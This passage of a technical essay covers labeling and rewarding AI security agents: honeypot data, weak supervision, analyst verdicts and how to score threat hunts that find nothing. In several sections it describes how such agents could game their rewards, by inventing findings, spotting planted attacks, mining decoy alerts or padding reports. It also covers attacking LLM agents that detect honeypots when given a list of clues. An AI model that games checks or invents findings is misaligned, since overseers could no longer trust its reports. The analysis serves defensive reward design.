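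Attackers may learn to recognize decoys. In the Tularosa data, only one expert correctly identified any, and the same person mistook several real machines for decoys. But those attackers had only a day, and *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier case study that gives more reason for concern. A team of three attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. In the first round, 83% of their exploits went to decoys, which were 19% of the machines. Before the last round, the researchers gave the team the decoy product's user guide, and the team avoided setting off any alerts.

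They did so by using slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network. Ferguson-Walter counts this as a success for the defender, which is fair if the aim is to slow an attacker down, but it makes decoys less useful for labeling because they stop recording intruders who know how they work. The best response is to use several kinds of decoy. An intruder who sends nothing across the network still reads files on the machine they already control, and a password planted in those files can catch them if they try it.

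### The BETH dataset

*BETH dataset* (Highnam, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few honeypot collections that record activity inside the machines as well as the traffic reaching them. It contains 8,004,918 events from 23 honeypots, which ran for about five hours in total at a major cloud provider. Each honeypot's data includes harmless activity and at most one attack.

Contact with a honeypot doesn't show that every record on it is malicious, because the machine's own software keeps running and produces harmless activity. BETH therefore has two labels for its process events. According to *Unsupervised anomaly detection on cybersecurity data streams* (2025), one marks events clearly tied to an attack, and the other marks unusual events that deserve an analyst's attention but aren't certainly malicious.

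In BETH's standard split, the training events come from eight machines, the validation events from four, and the test events from one, the only one with an attack. A good score therefore shows that a detector can pick out one attack on one machine, and anything else peculiar to that machine could help. BETH has real attackers, but its background is much easier than Calder's because the logs cover five hours on machines that nobody works on, with no monthly jobs, traveling employees or forgotten scripts.

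### AI agents that meet honeypots

Some attackers are now language-model agents, and defenders have begun to use language models in honeypots. In *Honeyval* (2026), a language model writes the replies that a web application would give. Most of the hacking agents tested interacted with this honeypot for significantly longer than with a rule-based one, and they largely failed to recognize that it was fake. Longer sessions give defenders more steps to label. The honeypot also cost less to run than the attacking agent in most pairings.

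Agents can be much better at recognizing honeypots when told what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues and in 19% without them. An attacker can copy a paragraph of clues into every agent instead of having a human team study a manual. Because anyone can inspect the code of these honeypots, the result is a stronger argument against using them unmodified than against decoys in general.

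Pasquini, Epp and colleagues try to get a more detailed label from each visit. Their traps run on real services and offer something worth stealing, such as deployment keys. To get the keys, the visitor has to name its model in the opening handshake and describe in writing the change it claims to be making. If the name is plausible, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it compares the writing with samples from known models.

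This method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them. Other probes, such as holding a request open to see when the visitor gives up, picked the right software around the model from four candidates in 92% of runs. Such labels would let defenders connect attacks on different honeypots to the same kind of agent. But these were test attacks with a known list of candidates, and a real attacker may use a model that isn't on the list.

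### Training on honeypot data

A detector trained on honeypot data can take the same kind of shortcut as one trained on injected attacks, because the honeypot's address alone separates these data from Calder's ordinary records. Araujo, Ayoade and colleagues write in *Crook-sourced Intrusion Detection as a Service* that honeypot data contain accidental connections and attacks by people too unskilled to spot a honeypot, but no attacks on services that people really use.

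The volume of honeypot records makes this worse. At the rate Valeros and Garcia recorded, a single honeypot would give Calder nearly eight million "attack" records a year, compared with the traces of one real intrusion. A developer can reduce the imbalance by discarding sources that contact many honeypots at once, since those are scanning everyone.

Araujo and colleagues propose a more thorough solution that puts the trap inside a working server. Suppose a program has a flaw that lets a visitor read past the end of a list. The usual patch checks the requested position and ends the request if it is too large. A "honey-patch" keeps the check but sends the connection to an isolated, unpatched copy of the server, where the exploit seems to work. The software automatically labels the session as an attack, because no ordinary request should fail the check. The attacker then continues in the copy,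 so the session also includes later steps that an early lockout would cut off.

Attacks and ordinary visits now arrive at the same address, so the address no longer distinguishes them. But the decoy copy holds no valuable data, so an attacker may behave differently there than on the real server. Araujo and colleagues tested the idea with simulated traffic and red teams on a test bed, so their results don't show how well it works against uninvited attackers.

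If a developer uses decoy touches to reward a hunting agent, the agent must not see the decoy's alert or any record that mentions the decoy. Otherwise it will learn to search for the decoy's name, which Calder's alert already does. The agent should earn its reward by finding the same intruder from the remaining records. It should not lose points for flagging sessions that touched no decoy, because most intruders may never touch one.

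The choice of decoy also determines which intruders the agent learns about. Calder's intruder exploited no flaw, so a honey-patch would not have detected the intrusion. The planted password would have produced a label on day 10, which was 51 days before the hunt produced one.

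## Learning from noisy rules and a few known attacks

A decoy provides labels only for intruders who touch it. Calder's detection rules and analysts cover far more of the network and produce labels every day, but many of those labels are wrong. Weak supervision means training a model on such labels. Positive-unlabeled learning starts from the few confirmed attacks and treats the status of every other record as unknown.

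### Three rules and one login

In weak supervision, a developer writes labeling functions, small programs that each take a record and return "malicious," "harmless" or no answer, which *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) calls abstaining. A labeling function can wrap a Sigma rule, a threat-intelligence list of attackers' addresses, or an analyst's closing verdict. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a system for writing these functions that also allows weak classifiers, such as a model trained on a different dataset.

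A label model then combines the functions' answers. The simplest is a majority vote, which counts a bad function as much as a good one. A better label model estimates how accurate each function is. It can do this without knowing the correct answers, because functions that are usually right tend to agree with each other.

Suppose three functions each vote on every alert at Calder, including one about the backup account's login on day 10.

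| Function | What it checks | Vote on the day 10 login |
|---|---|---|
| A | A Sigma rule for a program's account signing in from a new machine | Malicious |
| B | A list of attackers' addresses | Harmless |
| C | An analyst's quick verdict | Harmless |

Over several thousand alerts, A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong. Define a function's strength as the share of its votes that are right minus the share that are wrong. If the functions make their mistakes independently, then for any two of them

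share of agreements − share of disagreements = strength of the first × strength of the second

The left side is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

(strength of A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's strength is therefore 0.8, so it is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C. Functions that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other just as often, so the label model also has to assume that A, B and C do better than guessing.

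A's vote multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The votes of B and C divide the odds by 4 and 2.33. Together, the three votes multiply the odds by 0.96, so if attacks and harmless logins were equally common, the chance of an attack would be 49%. A majority vote would have labeled the login harmless. B should abstain here, because an address missing from a list is hardly evidence that the login is harmless. Without B's vote, the chance rises to 79%.

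These numbers fall sharply at a realistic base rate. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an alert that all three functions label malicious still has less than a 1% chance of being one. A single accuracy figure also means little at that rate, so the label model has to estimate each function's recall and false positive rate separately. Three functions give seven unknowns (three recalls, three false positive rates and the share of attacks), and the eight possible voting patterns give seven independent measurements. That is enough in theory, but nearly all the information about recall comes from the few alerts that are attacks.

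### When the rules share a mistake

Different Sigma rules are often based on the same public report on an attack. Suppose Calder replaces B with a rule that always gives the same answer as C. The two rules agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with A 66% of the time. The formula gives A a strength of √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32, or 66% accuracy, and gives the two matching rules a strength of 1. The label model therefore treats C as perfect, although it is wrong in 30% of cases, and labels the day 10 login harmless with complete confidence.

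If anyone knows which functions are related, the developer can tell the label model. With only three functions, the developer can't detect a relationship from the votes, because the estimate already uses all seven measurements. Detecting the copy takes more functions or some alerts that a person has investigated properly.

Votes that share a blind spot do the same kind of damage even when none copies another. On day 17 at Calder, the archiving program was ordinary, the storage service was not on any list of attackers' addresses, and the analyst closed the alert. Three independent votes of "harmless" would divide the odds of an attack by 84, but these three were all wrong for the same reason, which was that the intruder used nothing unusual.

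Different AI methods also miss some of the same attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of having a language model triage alerts. Of 225 alerts about attacks, all five methods missed 26 and all five caught 32. Independent errors can't explain both numbers, because missing 26 together would require an average miss rate of at least 65%, and catching 32 together would require an average catch rate of at least 68%. Some attacks were evidently easy for every method and others hard for every method. All five methods dismissed the same 905 alerts, and 26 of those (about 3%) were attacks.

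### Labels borrowed from endpoint alarms

Security researchers have used rules as labels for some time. *ESAFE* (2021) started from a SOC's existing rules and broke attackers' techniques down into labels for individual log records. *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) warns that standard methods for noisy labels don't handle data where one class is very rare. *Firenze* (2022) uses experts' weak signals to evaluate models rather than train them.

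*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (Drew, Zinar and colleagues, 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, reports results on live networks. It aims to catch intruders who query Active Directory, where Windows networks keep their lists of users, groups and computers. Any employee's account can read these lists, and administrators query them all day. CrowdStrike's experts had produced only about five new signatures a year by hand for malicious queries.

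Drew and colleagues started with about 6 billion queries that 367 customers made over 90 days, and kept the 1.3 million that were uncommon for the customer. They labeled a query malicious if the same user had set off one of 31 reliable endpoint alarms, such as one for password theft, within an hour of it. A longer window would have produced more examples but also mislabeled more harmless queries. The rule marked 8,344 queries as malicious and the rest as harmless.

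They then trained XGBoost on the queries, with no user in both the training and test data. At its loosest setting, the classifier detected 65% of the test queries that were labeled malicious, with about one false alarm per customer per day and a precision of 9%. The classifier needed infrastructure that wasn't ready, so in the meantime they used similar models to find signatures that existing products could run. Statistical tests cut 7,705 candidate signatures to 54.

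| Test of the 54 signatures | Alarms | Precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the borrowed labels | 979 | 84% | 82–86% |
| Live, judged by CrowdStrike's analysts | 81 | 81% | 72–88% |

Drew and colleagues conclude that the test on borrowed labels was a reliable guide to live performance. That is a fair conclusion about the signatures' precision, though the live sample is small. They can't measure recall on live networks because analysts review only the queries that a signature flags. The classifier's 65% recall covers only users who had set off another alarm within the hour. If Calder's intruder queried the directory on day 3, no alarm came within the hour, so this method would have labeled the queries harmless. Some of the classifier's apparent false alarms may be unlabeled attacks of the same sort.

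### Verdicts from working analysts

Analysts' verdicts are the most plentiful human labels in security. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the largest public collection of them, Microsoft's GUIDE, which covers about a million incidents at 6,100 organizations over two weeks. The customer's own analysts labeled each incident a true positive, a false positive, or a benign positive, which roughly means a correct alert about activity that poses no threat.

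The labels that Freitas and Gharib call ground truth are triage verdicts that nobody checked against what happened. Microsoft's training data also leaves out incidents that no analyst graded. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that this biases their models, since analysts don't grade every type of incident.

In a test on incidents from the region that supplied GUIDE, 81% of the triage model's errors involved the third category, benign positives. Freitas and Gharib attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition of the category. They describe mistaking an attack for one of the other two categories as rare, at 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test. The model missed 220 (19%) of the 1,149 incidents that analysts had marked as attacks.

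A verdict also reflects what a particular SOC wants done. For *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) worked with a SOC whose junior analysts dismiss failed attacks and minor policy violations along with false alarms. A model trained on these verdicts would learn what that SOC escalates rather than what is malicious. The researchers had two analysts separately examine each of 200 alerts, 22 of which came from replayed attacks. The analysts investigated the alerts differently and often relied on assumptions without looking at all the relevant evidence.

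Analysts can also be right for the wrong reason. In the field study of twelve SOC employees in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 83% of verdicts were correct, but only 39% of explanations matched the real cause of the alarm. Training a language model on the written explanations as well as the verdicts would teach it mostly wrong reasons. Analysts interviewed for *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) said they often can't decide whether an alert is false without knowing what the machine is for.

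*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compares analysts' verdicts with those of an AI assistant on 108 tickets at a university's SOC. The two matched on 72 tickets and contradicted each other on seven. In one of the seven, the assistant was clearly wrong because it treated a malware sample cited in the alert's reference links as if it were on the computer. The other six were judgment calls. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing, so the filed tickets overstate how certain the findings were.

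These analysts were reading the assistant's drafts when they decided, and they filed 35 of them word for word. Their agreement with the assistant is therefore weak evidence that either was right. An agent rewarded for matching such tickets would partly be learning to match another AI.

### What agreement with analysts teaches

Suppose an agent earns 1 for matching the analyst's verdict and 0 otherwise. If analysts misjudge a certain kind of alert 17% of the time, at random, the correct verdict earns 0.83 on average and the wrong one 0.17. Training still leads the agent to the correct verdict, so it ends up more accurate than the analysts.

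If analysts misjudge overnight uploads to a familiar storage service 60% of the time, the correct verdict gets an average reward of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6, so the agent learns to be wrong every time. Rewarding agreement with analysts therefore keeps the agent from copying their occasional errors, but makes it always repeat their usual ones. The second effect matters more for Calder, because an intruder who imitates routine work relies on analysts usually misjudging it.

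*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) guards against one consequence of this. It adapts a language-model agent to the verdicts of a large company's SOC by repeatedly rewriting the agent's triage instructions. A new version is acceptable only if it escalates every alert that the analysts escalated in a set of 100 past alerts. The agent was then tested on four kinds of later alerts. For three kinds, it escalated everything the analysts had. For the fourth, it escalated 80.7%, compared with 49–58% for competing methods. One of the four test sets had only five escalated alerts, and catching all five is consistent with a true recall as low as 55%.

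Chen and colleagues say that their labels reflect the company's priorities and risk tolerance, not a universal ground truth. The agent can't do better than the analysts on attacks they habitually dismiss, because those count as false alarms in its training. Chen and colleagues also rebuild the training set from recent alerts instead of adding to the old one, because the right verdict on an alert can change. Once the firewall blocks an attacker's address, for example, analysts may start dismissing alerts about it.

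### A few known attacks and everything else

Positive-unlabeled learning drops the claim that the remaining records are harmless. Its best-known result comes from Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, who published it in 2008. Let x be what a log shows about a record, y = 1 if the record is malicious, and s = 1 if someone has labeled it as an attack. Assume that nobody labels harmless records as attacks, and that every attack has the same chance c of receiving a label, whatever it looks like. A record then has a label only if it is malicious and someone found it:

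P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

A developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict s, whether a record has a label, and divide the classifier's score by c. If c is 0.4 and the classifier gives a record a score of 0.3, the chance that the record is malicious is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The correction for late labels, p × F(t), is the same equation, except that c depends on the record's age.

To estimate c, the developer averages the classifier's scores on known attacks it hasn't seen. If records like these are always malicious, the average equals c. But if half the records that look like the backup account's login are harmless, the classifier scores them at 0.2 instead of 0.4. The developer then estimates c as 0.2, and dividing a score of 0.3 by c gives an impossible probability of 1.5.

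Dividing by c doesn't change the order of the records, so a wrong value of c still leaves the most suspicious record at the top. A value that is wrong for only some attacks does more harm. Suppose c is 0.4 overall, but the detection propensity of quiet attacks is only 0.1. If a record that resembles a quiet attack scores 0.05, the method returns 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, while the true probability is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. Under Canale's triage reward, which favors closing an alert when the chance of an attack is below 0.4, the agent would wrongly close this alert instead of sending it for review.

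Another approach corrects the training penalty instead of the score. To train a classifier, a developer needs its average penalty on attacks and its average penalty on harmless records. The known attacks supply the first. No confirmed harmless records exist for the second, but the full set of records is a mixture of attacks and harmless records, so the developer can subtract the attacks' part. If π is the share of all records that are malicious, then

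harmless part = average penalty for calling every record harmless − π × average penalty for calling the known attacks harmless

For example, suppose π is 10% and the average penalty is 0.5 over all records and 3.0 over known attacks. The harmless part is then 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.2. Adding π times the penalty for missing the known attacks gives the unbiased risk estimator, which is correct on average for any fixed classifier.

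A flexible model can make the subtraction go negative by memorizing the known attacks. Suppose the average penalty for calling a record harmless rises to 8 on the known attacks but is 0.4 over all records. The harmless part is then 0.4 − 0.1 × 8 = −0.4, although no real penalty can be negative. Training would keep pushing this number down without making the model any better at recognizing attacks. The non-negative risk estimator replaces any negative value of the harmless part with zero, so lowering it further no longer reduces the loss.

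Both estimators need π. In the first example, the harmless part would be 0.35 if π were 5% and 0.05 if it were 15%. The labels don't determine π. If 4% of the alerts in a queue are labeled as attacks, analysts may have found 40% of the attacks in a queue where 10% of alerts are attacks, or 10% of the attacks in a queue where 40% are. Both estimators also assume that the known attacks resemble the unknown ones, which is again the assumption that c is constant.

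A simpler method, positive-unlabeled bagging, needs neither number. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses it to look for illicit massage businesses in mobility data. The method draws a random sample of unlabeled cases as large as the set of known positives, treats the sample as negative, and trains a classifier. It repeats this many times with new samples and averages the classifiers' scores. This suits intrusion detection well because attacks are so rare. At the Illinois center's rate, a random sample of 100 alerts would have only a 1% chance of containing one.

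*Hidden in Plain Sight* tests the method by hiding some known positives among the unlabeled cases and checking whether the classifier finds them. A developer could do the same with known intrusions, but all of these were easy enough for somebody to discover. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) mentions a method that applies positive-unlabeled learning to web attacks, using the content of web requests.

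### Letting the chance of discovery vary

If the developer knows the chance of discovery e for each kind of attack, inverse-propensity weighting can also correct for the unlabeled records. Each labeled attack counts as 1/e attacks and 1 − 1/e harmless records. For example, a labeled quiet attack with an e of 0.1 counts as ten attacks and minus nine harmless records. On average, the minus nine cancels the nine similar attacks that nobody found, which the training data treats as harmless.

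Since e is usually unknown, some methods estimate it along with the probability of an attack. This requires an extra assumption, for instance that discovery depends only on which security software a computer runs, because the data alone can't separate the two. A score of 0.05 could come from a record with a 50% chance of being malicious and a 10% chance of being discovered if it is, or from a record with a 10% chance of being malicious and a 50% chance of being discovered if it is.

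Attacks from an outside source can show which value of e is more likely. If a red team carries out ten quiet attacks and the SOC labels one of them, e is probably nearer 0.1 than 0.4, because with an e of 0.4 the SOC would label one or none only about 5% of the time.

### Choosing what analysts check

Active learning lets the model choose which records a person labels next. The usual strategy, uncertainty sampling, picks the records whose scores are closest to 50%. At Calder, the day 10 login scored 49%, so it would go to the top of the list. Investigating it would provide a label for the login and show that functions B and C had been wrong.

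Uncertainty sampling would never select the day 17 upload, since all three functions labeled it harmless. The method directs analysts to alerts the model is unsure about, so a SOC that uses it still needs random audits of closed alerts. If Calder's analysts could investigate 20 alerts a week in depth, they might take 15 from the model's list and 5 at random.

In *Cyber Situation Awareness with Active Learning for Intrusion Detection*, McElwee and Cannady (2019) tested intrusion detection with few labels on 700,001 network events of staged UNSW traffic, requesting about 40 labels per round. A classifier trained on one round's labels found only about a third of the attack events, whether they picked the events to label at random or took one from each group of similar events. But when they added up the verdicts for each computer over four rounds, or 160 labels, the method singled out all four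 attacking computers.

The conditions were much easier than Calder's. A program that never made mistakes gave the labels instead of a person. The reported averages imply that about 3% of the events were attacks, and whenever a sample contained no attacks, the program drew another. The 160 labels don't appear to include the discarded samples. If one event in 10,000 were an attack, a random sample of 40 would contain an attack only 0.4% of the time.

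### Which of these labels can serve as a reward

A reward can use labels from confirmed attacks without assuming anything about the other records. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each alarm on a record with a confirmed attack label and loses 0.04 for every alarm. If p is the chance that a record is malicious and c is the chance that a malicious record has a confirmed label, an alarm earns c × p − 0.04 on average, so it is worth raising when p is above 0.04 / c. For attacks with a c of 0.4, this threshold is 10%. If c were the same for all attacks, the designer could adjust the penalty until the threshold produced a number of alarms that analysts could handle.

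For quiet attacks with a c of 0.1, however, the threshold for raising an alarm is 40% instead of 10%. A reward of 4 for each confirmed quiet attack would bring the threshold back to 10%, but the designer needs to know c for each kind of attack and have enough confirmed quiet attacks to train on.

As with decoys, borrowed labels are safe only if the agent can't see their source. CrowdStrike's classifier received the directory query and its metadata but not the endpoint alarm that supplied the label. An agent with access to all the logs could search for endpoint alarms, flag every directory query within an hour of one, and earn full reward for repeating alarms the SOC already has.

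Analysts' everyday behavior is the least suitable source of reward. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes how Microsoft ranks incidents by urgency. Its formula is based mainly on how rare each feature of an incident is, and avoids depending directly on what the paper calls "sparse or biased operational signals." For testing, security experts who couldn't see the formula's scores reviewed every incident in a queue, then chose and ranked the 20 that analysts should look at first. Freitas and colleagues added 9,980 of these expert priority labels to GUIDE, but they consider such rankings too expensive for training.

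Freitas and colleagues also found that users kept the formula's default order in 97.4% of sessions. They treat this as a sign that customers use the feature, not as evidence that the ranking is right. Used as a reward, the figure would suggest a nearly perfect ranking, but people seldom change a default.

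## How to reward a hunt that finds nothing

An honest hunting agent will report no intrusion most of the time, because intruders are rare. An agent that barely looked would file the same report. The reward designer has to tell the two apart, usually without knowing whether there was an intruder.

### Three causes of an empty hunt

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an intruder is present at the start of each of Calder's hunts. Calder's logs hold usable traces of three intruders in four, and the search finds four in five of those, so a hunt finds an intruder who is there 60% of the time. Assume for now that hunts never produce false findings.

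| Situation | Out of 1,000 hunts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intruder | 980 | Empty |
| Intruder left no usable trace in the logs | 5 | Empty |
| Intruder left traces, but the search missed them | 3 | Empty |
| Intruder left traces, and the search found them | 12 | Find |

The intrusion at Calder could have led to any of the three empty results. A hunt in the week before the phishing email would have found nothing because this intruder had not broken in yet. On day 61, a search of only the past 30 days would have missed records that Calder still had. If Calder had deleted its login logs after 30 days, no search on day 61 could have found the login from day 10.

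The last two causes need different remedies. Better searching could find three of the eight missed intruders in the table, but finding the other five would take better logs. Logs also seem to be the larger worry in practice. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 500 practitioners and managers in 2026. Half named data quality or quantity as their biggest barrier to hunting, and 45% named a lack of skilled staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Overtakes Skills as Top Threat Hunting Challenge, SANS Study Find*. Josh Lemon, who wrote the survey report, says the most capable hunter can "still come up empty" when the telemetry is incomplete.

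### What an empty result is worth

Of the 988 empty hunts in the table, eight had an intruder. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(intruder | empty hunt) = (0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98) = 0.8%

An empty hunt therefore cuts the chance of an intruder from 2% to 0.8%. Repeating the same queries on the same logs would not lower it further, because they would return the same records. Better queries could find the three intruders that the search missed, which would bring the chance down to 0.5%, the lowest it can go until Calder improves its logging.

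The US Navy developed search theory, the mathematics behind this calculation, to hunt submarines in the Second World War. Searchers divide an area into cells and give each cell a probability that the target is there and a probability that a search would find it if it is. When a search of one cell fails, the probability that the target is there falls and the probabilities for the other cells rise. The best cell to search next is the one with the highest chance of a find for the effort, which may not be the cell most likely to hold the target. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder is in Calder's cloud service, where a hunt would find one 10% of the time, and a 0.5% chance that one is using a program's account, where a hunt would find one 80% of the time. The cloud hunt has a 0.1% chance of a find and the account hunt has a 0.4% chance, so Calder should hunt through the accounts first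 if both take equally long.

A search that finds nothing is misleading if its chance of detection was overstated. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, ships listened for its underwater beacons near its last known position and heard nothing, so searchers then looked elsewhere. In 2011 analysts allowed for the possibility that the beacons had failed, and searchers soon found the wreck in an area where ships had already listened.

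Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Suppose Calder can pay $100,000 for a full examination of its computers, and the examination always finds and removes an intruder. An intruder left alone would cost $10 million. The examination is worth buying when the chance of an intruder is above 1%.

| Chance of an intruder before the hunt | Best choice without a hunt | Expected cost without a hunt | Expected cost with a hunt | Value of the hunt |
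|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Examine everything | $100,000 | $81,200 | $18,800 |
| 0.5% | Do nothing | $50,000 | $20,300 | $29,700 |

In the first row, all $18,800 comes from empty hunts. Calder would buy the examination anyway, so a find wouldn't change its decision, but an empty hunt lets it save the money. In the second row, all the value comes from finds, because Calder would do nothing without a hunt and an empty result doesn't change that. Counting only finds would therefore undervalue hunting most when Calder has the most reason to worry.

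These values assume that the hunt finds 60% of intruders. If it found only 10%, an empty result would lower the chance of an intruder from 2% to only 1.8%, and Calder would be wrong to cancel the examination. A designer who gave every empty report a fixed reward would reward a careful search and no search at all equally.

### Why rewarding finds alone fails

Suppose an agent earns 1 for a confirmed find and 0 otherwise. If 2% of training tasks contain an intruder and an honest hunt leads to a confirmed find in 60% of those tasks, honest hunting earns 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 per hunt on average. In the other 98% of tasks, every honest attempt scores 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing the attempts. If the designer also subtracts 0.02 for the computing time of a full hunt, the agent earns more by not hunting.

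An agent can get much more reward by inventing findings than by reporting honestly. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 5% of invented findings. An agent that hunts honestly but invents a finding whenever it comes up empty gets an expected reward of 0.012 + 0.988 × 0.05 = 0.061, about five times the 0.012 an honest agent gets. A 5% error rate is optimistic, since the SOC analysts in the field study of triage decisions were wrong about one alert in six.

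The designer can charge a penalty c for a false claim. If p is the probability that a claim is true, and silence earns 0, claiming earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

The expected reward for a claim is positive when its chance of acceptance, p, is above c / (1 + c), where an accepted claim earns 1 and a rejected claim loses c. A penalty of 4 therefore makes claiming worthwhile above 80%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Inventing findings now lowers the expected reward, because a claim with a 5% chance of acceptance earns −0.9 on average when c is 1.

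A large penalty c also discourages honest hunters. An agent that makes a false claim in 1% of the hunts with no intruder earns 0.012 − 0.0098 × c per hunt, which is negative when c is above about 1.2. It then does better by never claiming anything, unless it can tell its stronger claims from its weaker ones.

*OpenSec* (2026), a test environment for incident-response agents, deliberately makes a similar choice. Its reward gives a point for each correct identification and penalizes containing the wrong thing, because isolating the wrong server stops people from working, but it doesn't penalize letting the attacker continue. *OpenSec* acknowledges that the total reward alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy an agent. Its designers could have penalized inaction because they staged the attacks, but a designer who uses real hunts usually can't.

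### Planting attacks in secret

A designer can make some empty reports checkable by planting attacks in a random share of hunts without telling the agent which ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

Suppose Calder plants an attack in 10% of hunts and gives a reward of 1 for finding it and −1 for missing it. An agent that always reports nothing averages −0.1 per hunt. An agent that finds 60% of attacks averages 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02 from the planted attacks and about 0.011 from real ones. The second agent's average is 0.13 higher, about 11 times the margin without planted attacks.

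Planted attacks also provide the detection rate that Calder needs to interpret an empty hunt. If the agent finds 30 of 50 planted attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 46% to 72%. If the chance that an intruder is present was 2% before the hunt, an empty hunt lowers it to between 0.6% and 1.1%.

If Calder plants an attack by injecting records into the logs, it tests only whether the agent finds them, which happens 80% of the time in the example. Using that figure, Calder would estimate a 0.4% chance of an intruder after a hunt that finds nothing, half the correct value. If an operator instead carries out the attack on a Calder computer, the test also covers whether the logs record it. Either way, the measured rate applies only to the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant.

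An agent could exploit planted attacks in several ways:

- It could recognize them by the flaws that injection leaves, such as record numbers out of sequence.
- If Calder planted exactly one attack in every ten hunts, the agent could stop searching once it had found that one. Deciding at random for each hunt prevents this.
- It could report the planted attack and stop, leaving a real intruder in the same logs. The reward should therefore pay for every intruder found.

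The agent can adapt to the planting rate even if the rate is secret, because training rewards whatever behavior suits that rate. With planted attacks in 10% of hunts, the chance of an intruder in training is 11.8%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 50 then makes an intrusion 87% likely, so the agent should claim one if the penalty for a false claim is 4. After deployment, the chance is 2%, so the same evidence makes an intrusion only 51% likely and the agent shouldn't make the claim. The designer can correct for this by raising the penalty during training from 4 to about 26.

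As with injected attacks, somebody has to investigate any claim that matches no planted attack before the agent loses points for it. In the example, about two hunts in 100 produce such claims, so the work is manageable.

### Scoring stated probabilities

The agent could end each hunt by stating a probability q that an intruder is present, instead of claiming one or staying silent. The quadratic scoring rule then gives a penalty of (1 − q)² if there was an intruder and q² if there wasn't. If the agent believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p, so the agent does best by stating what it believes. A hunt that finds nothing can then earn credit for a well-founded estimate such as 0.8%.

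The reward for searching is still small. An agent that always states 2% without looking has an average penalty of 0.0196. One that searches, then states 100% after a find and 0.8% after an empty hunt, has an average penalty of 0.0079, so searching lowers the penalty by only 0.012. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, widens the gap, with average penalties of 0.098 and 0.046. Its penalty is infinite when an agent states 0% and an intruder was there, so a designer has to cap it.

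To apply either rule, the designer must know whether an intruder was present in each hunt. Suppose Calder treats every hunt as clean unless somebody later discovers an intruder, and only one in ten missed intruders is ever discovered. After an empty hunt, the agent minimizes its expected penalty by stating a 0.08% chance that an intruder is present instead of the true 0.8%. It learns to predict whether anyone will discover an intruder, rather than whether one is present. The designer can avoid this by scoring only hunts where the answer is known, such as those in a cyber range where some exercises have no attacker, and correcting for how common attacks are in the range.

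Checking only that the stated probabilities match the frequencies is not enough. An agent that never searches and always states 2% would pass, because an intruder is present in 2% of its hunts.

### Credit for the search

A program can check what an agent searched even when nobody knows what was there to find. Calder's analyst searched 90 days of logins by program accounts, so an agent that searched only 30 days of the same logins could earn a third of the credit. But an agent could earn full credit by running one query over everything and reading only the first ten rows. Requiring an explanation for each suspicious record would help. A program could check that the agent's report addressed all 14 unusual logins the analyst found, but not whether the explanations were true.

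Requiring agents to cite evidence limits how much they can invent. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) requires agents' claims to cite evidence identifiers that exist in the case files, and it places text that reads like a generic incident report in the outermost scoring ring. An agent can still cite real records that prove nothing, so APTInvestBench checks whether the cited records are sufficient. Records can be sufficient to prove that an intruder did something, but no set of records can prove that a hunt was right to find nothing.

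Wu and colleagues give partial credit for intermediate findings, but their published algorithm deducts nothing for wrong entries. An agent could therefore earn partial credit by listing every account and address it had seen, without knowing which ones mattered.

*TIBlender* (2026) uses a step reward to train an agent that investigates clusters of social media posts about security threats. At each of up to ten steps, the agent chooses one of 18 lines of inquiry or stops, and the reward balances depth against repetition. The system keeps learning from its recent investigations, but only from those behind reports rated above medium severity. The same rule in threat hunting would discard nearly every good hunt that found nothing.

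In the most detailed of these experiments, *I2C-GRPO* trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to triage alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic. At each step, the model either asks a question about the network records or gives a verdict. Other models look up the answers and check the verdict.

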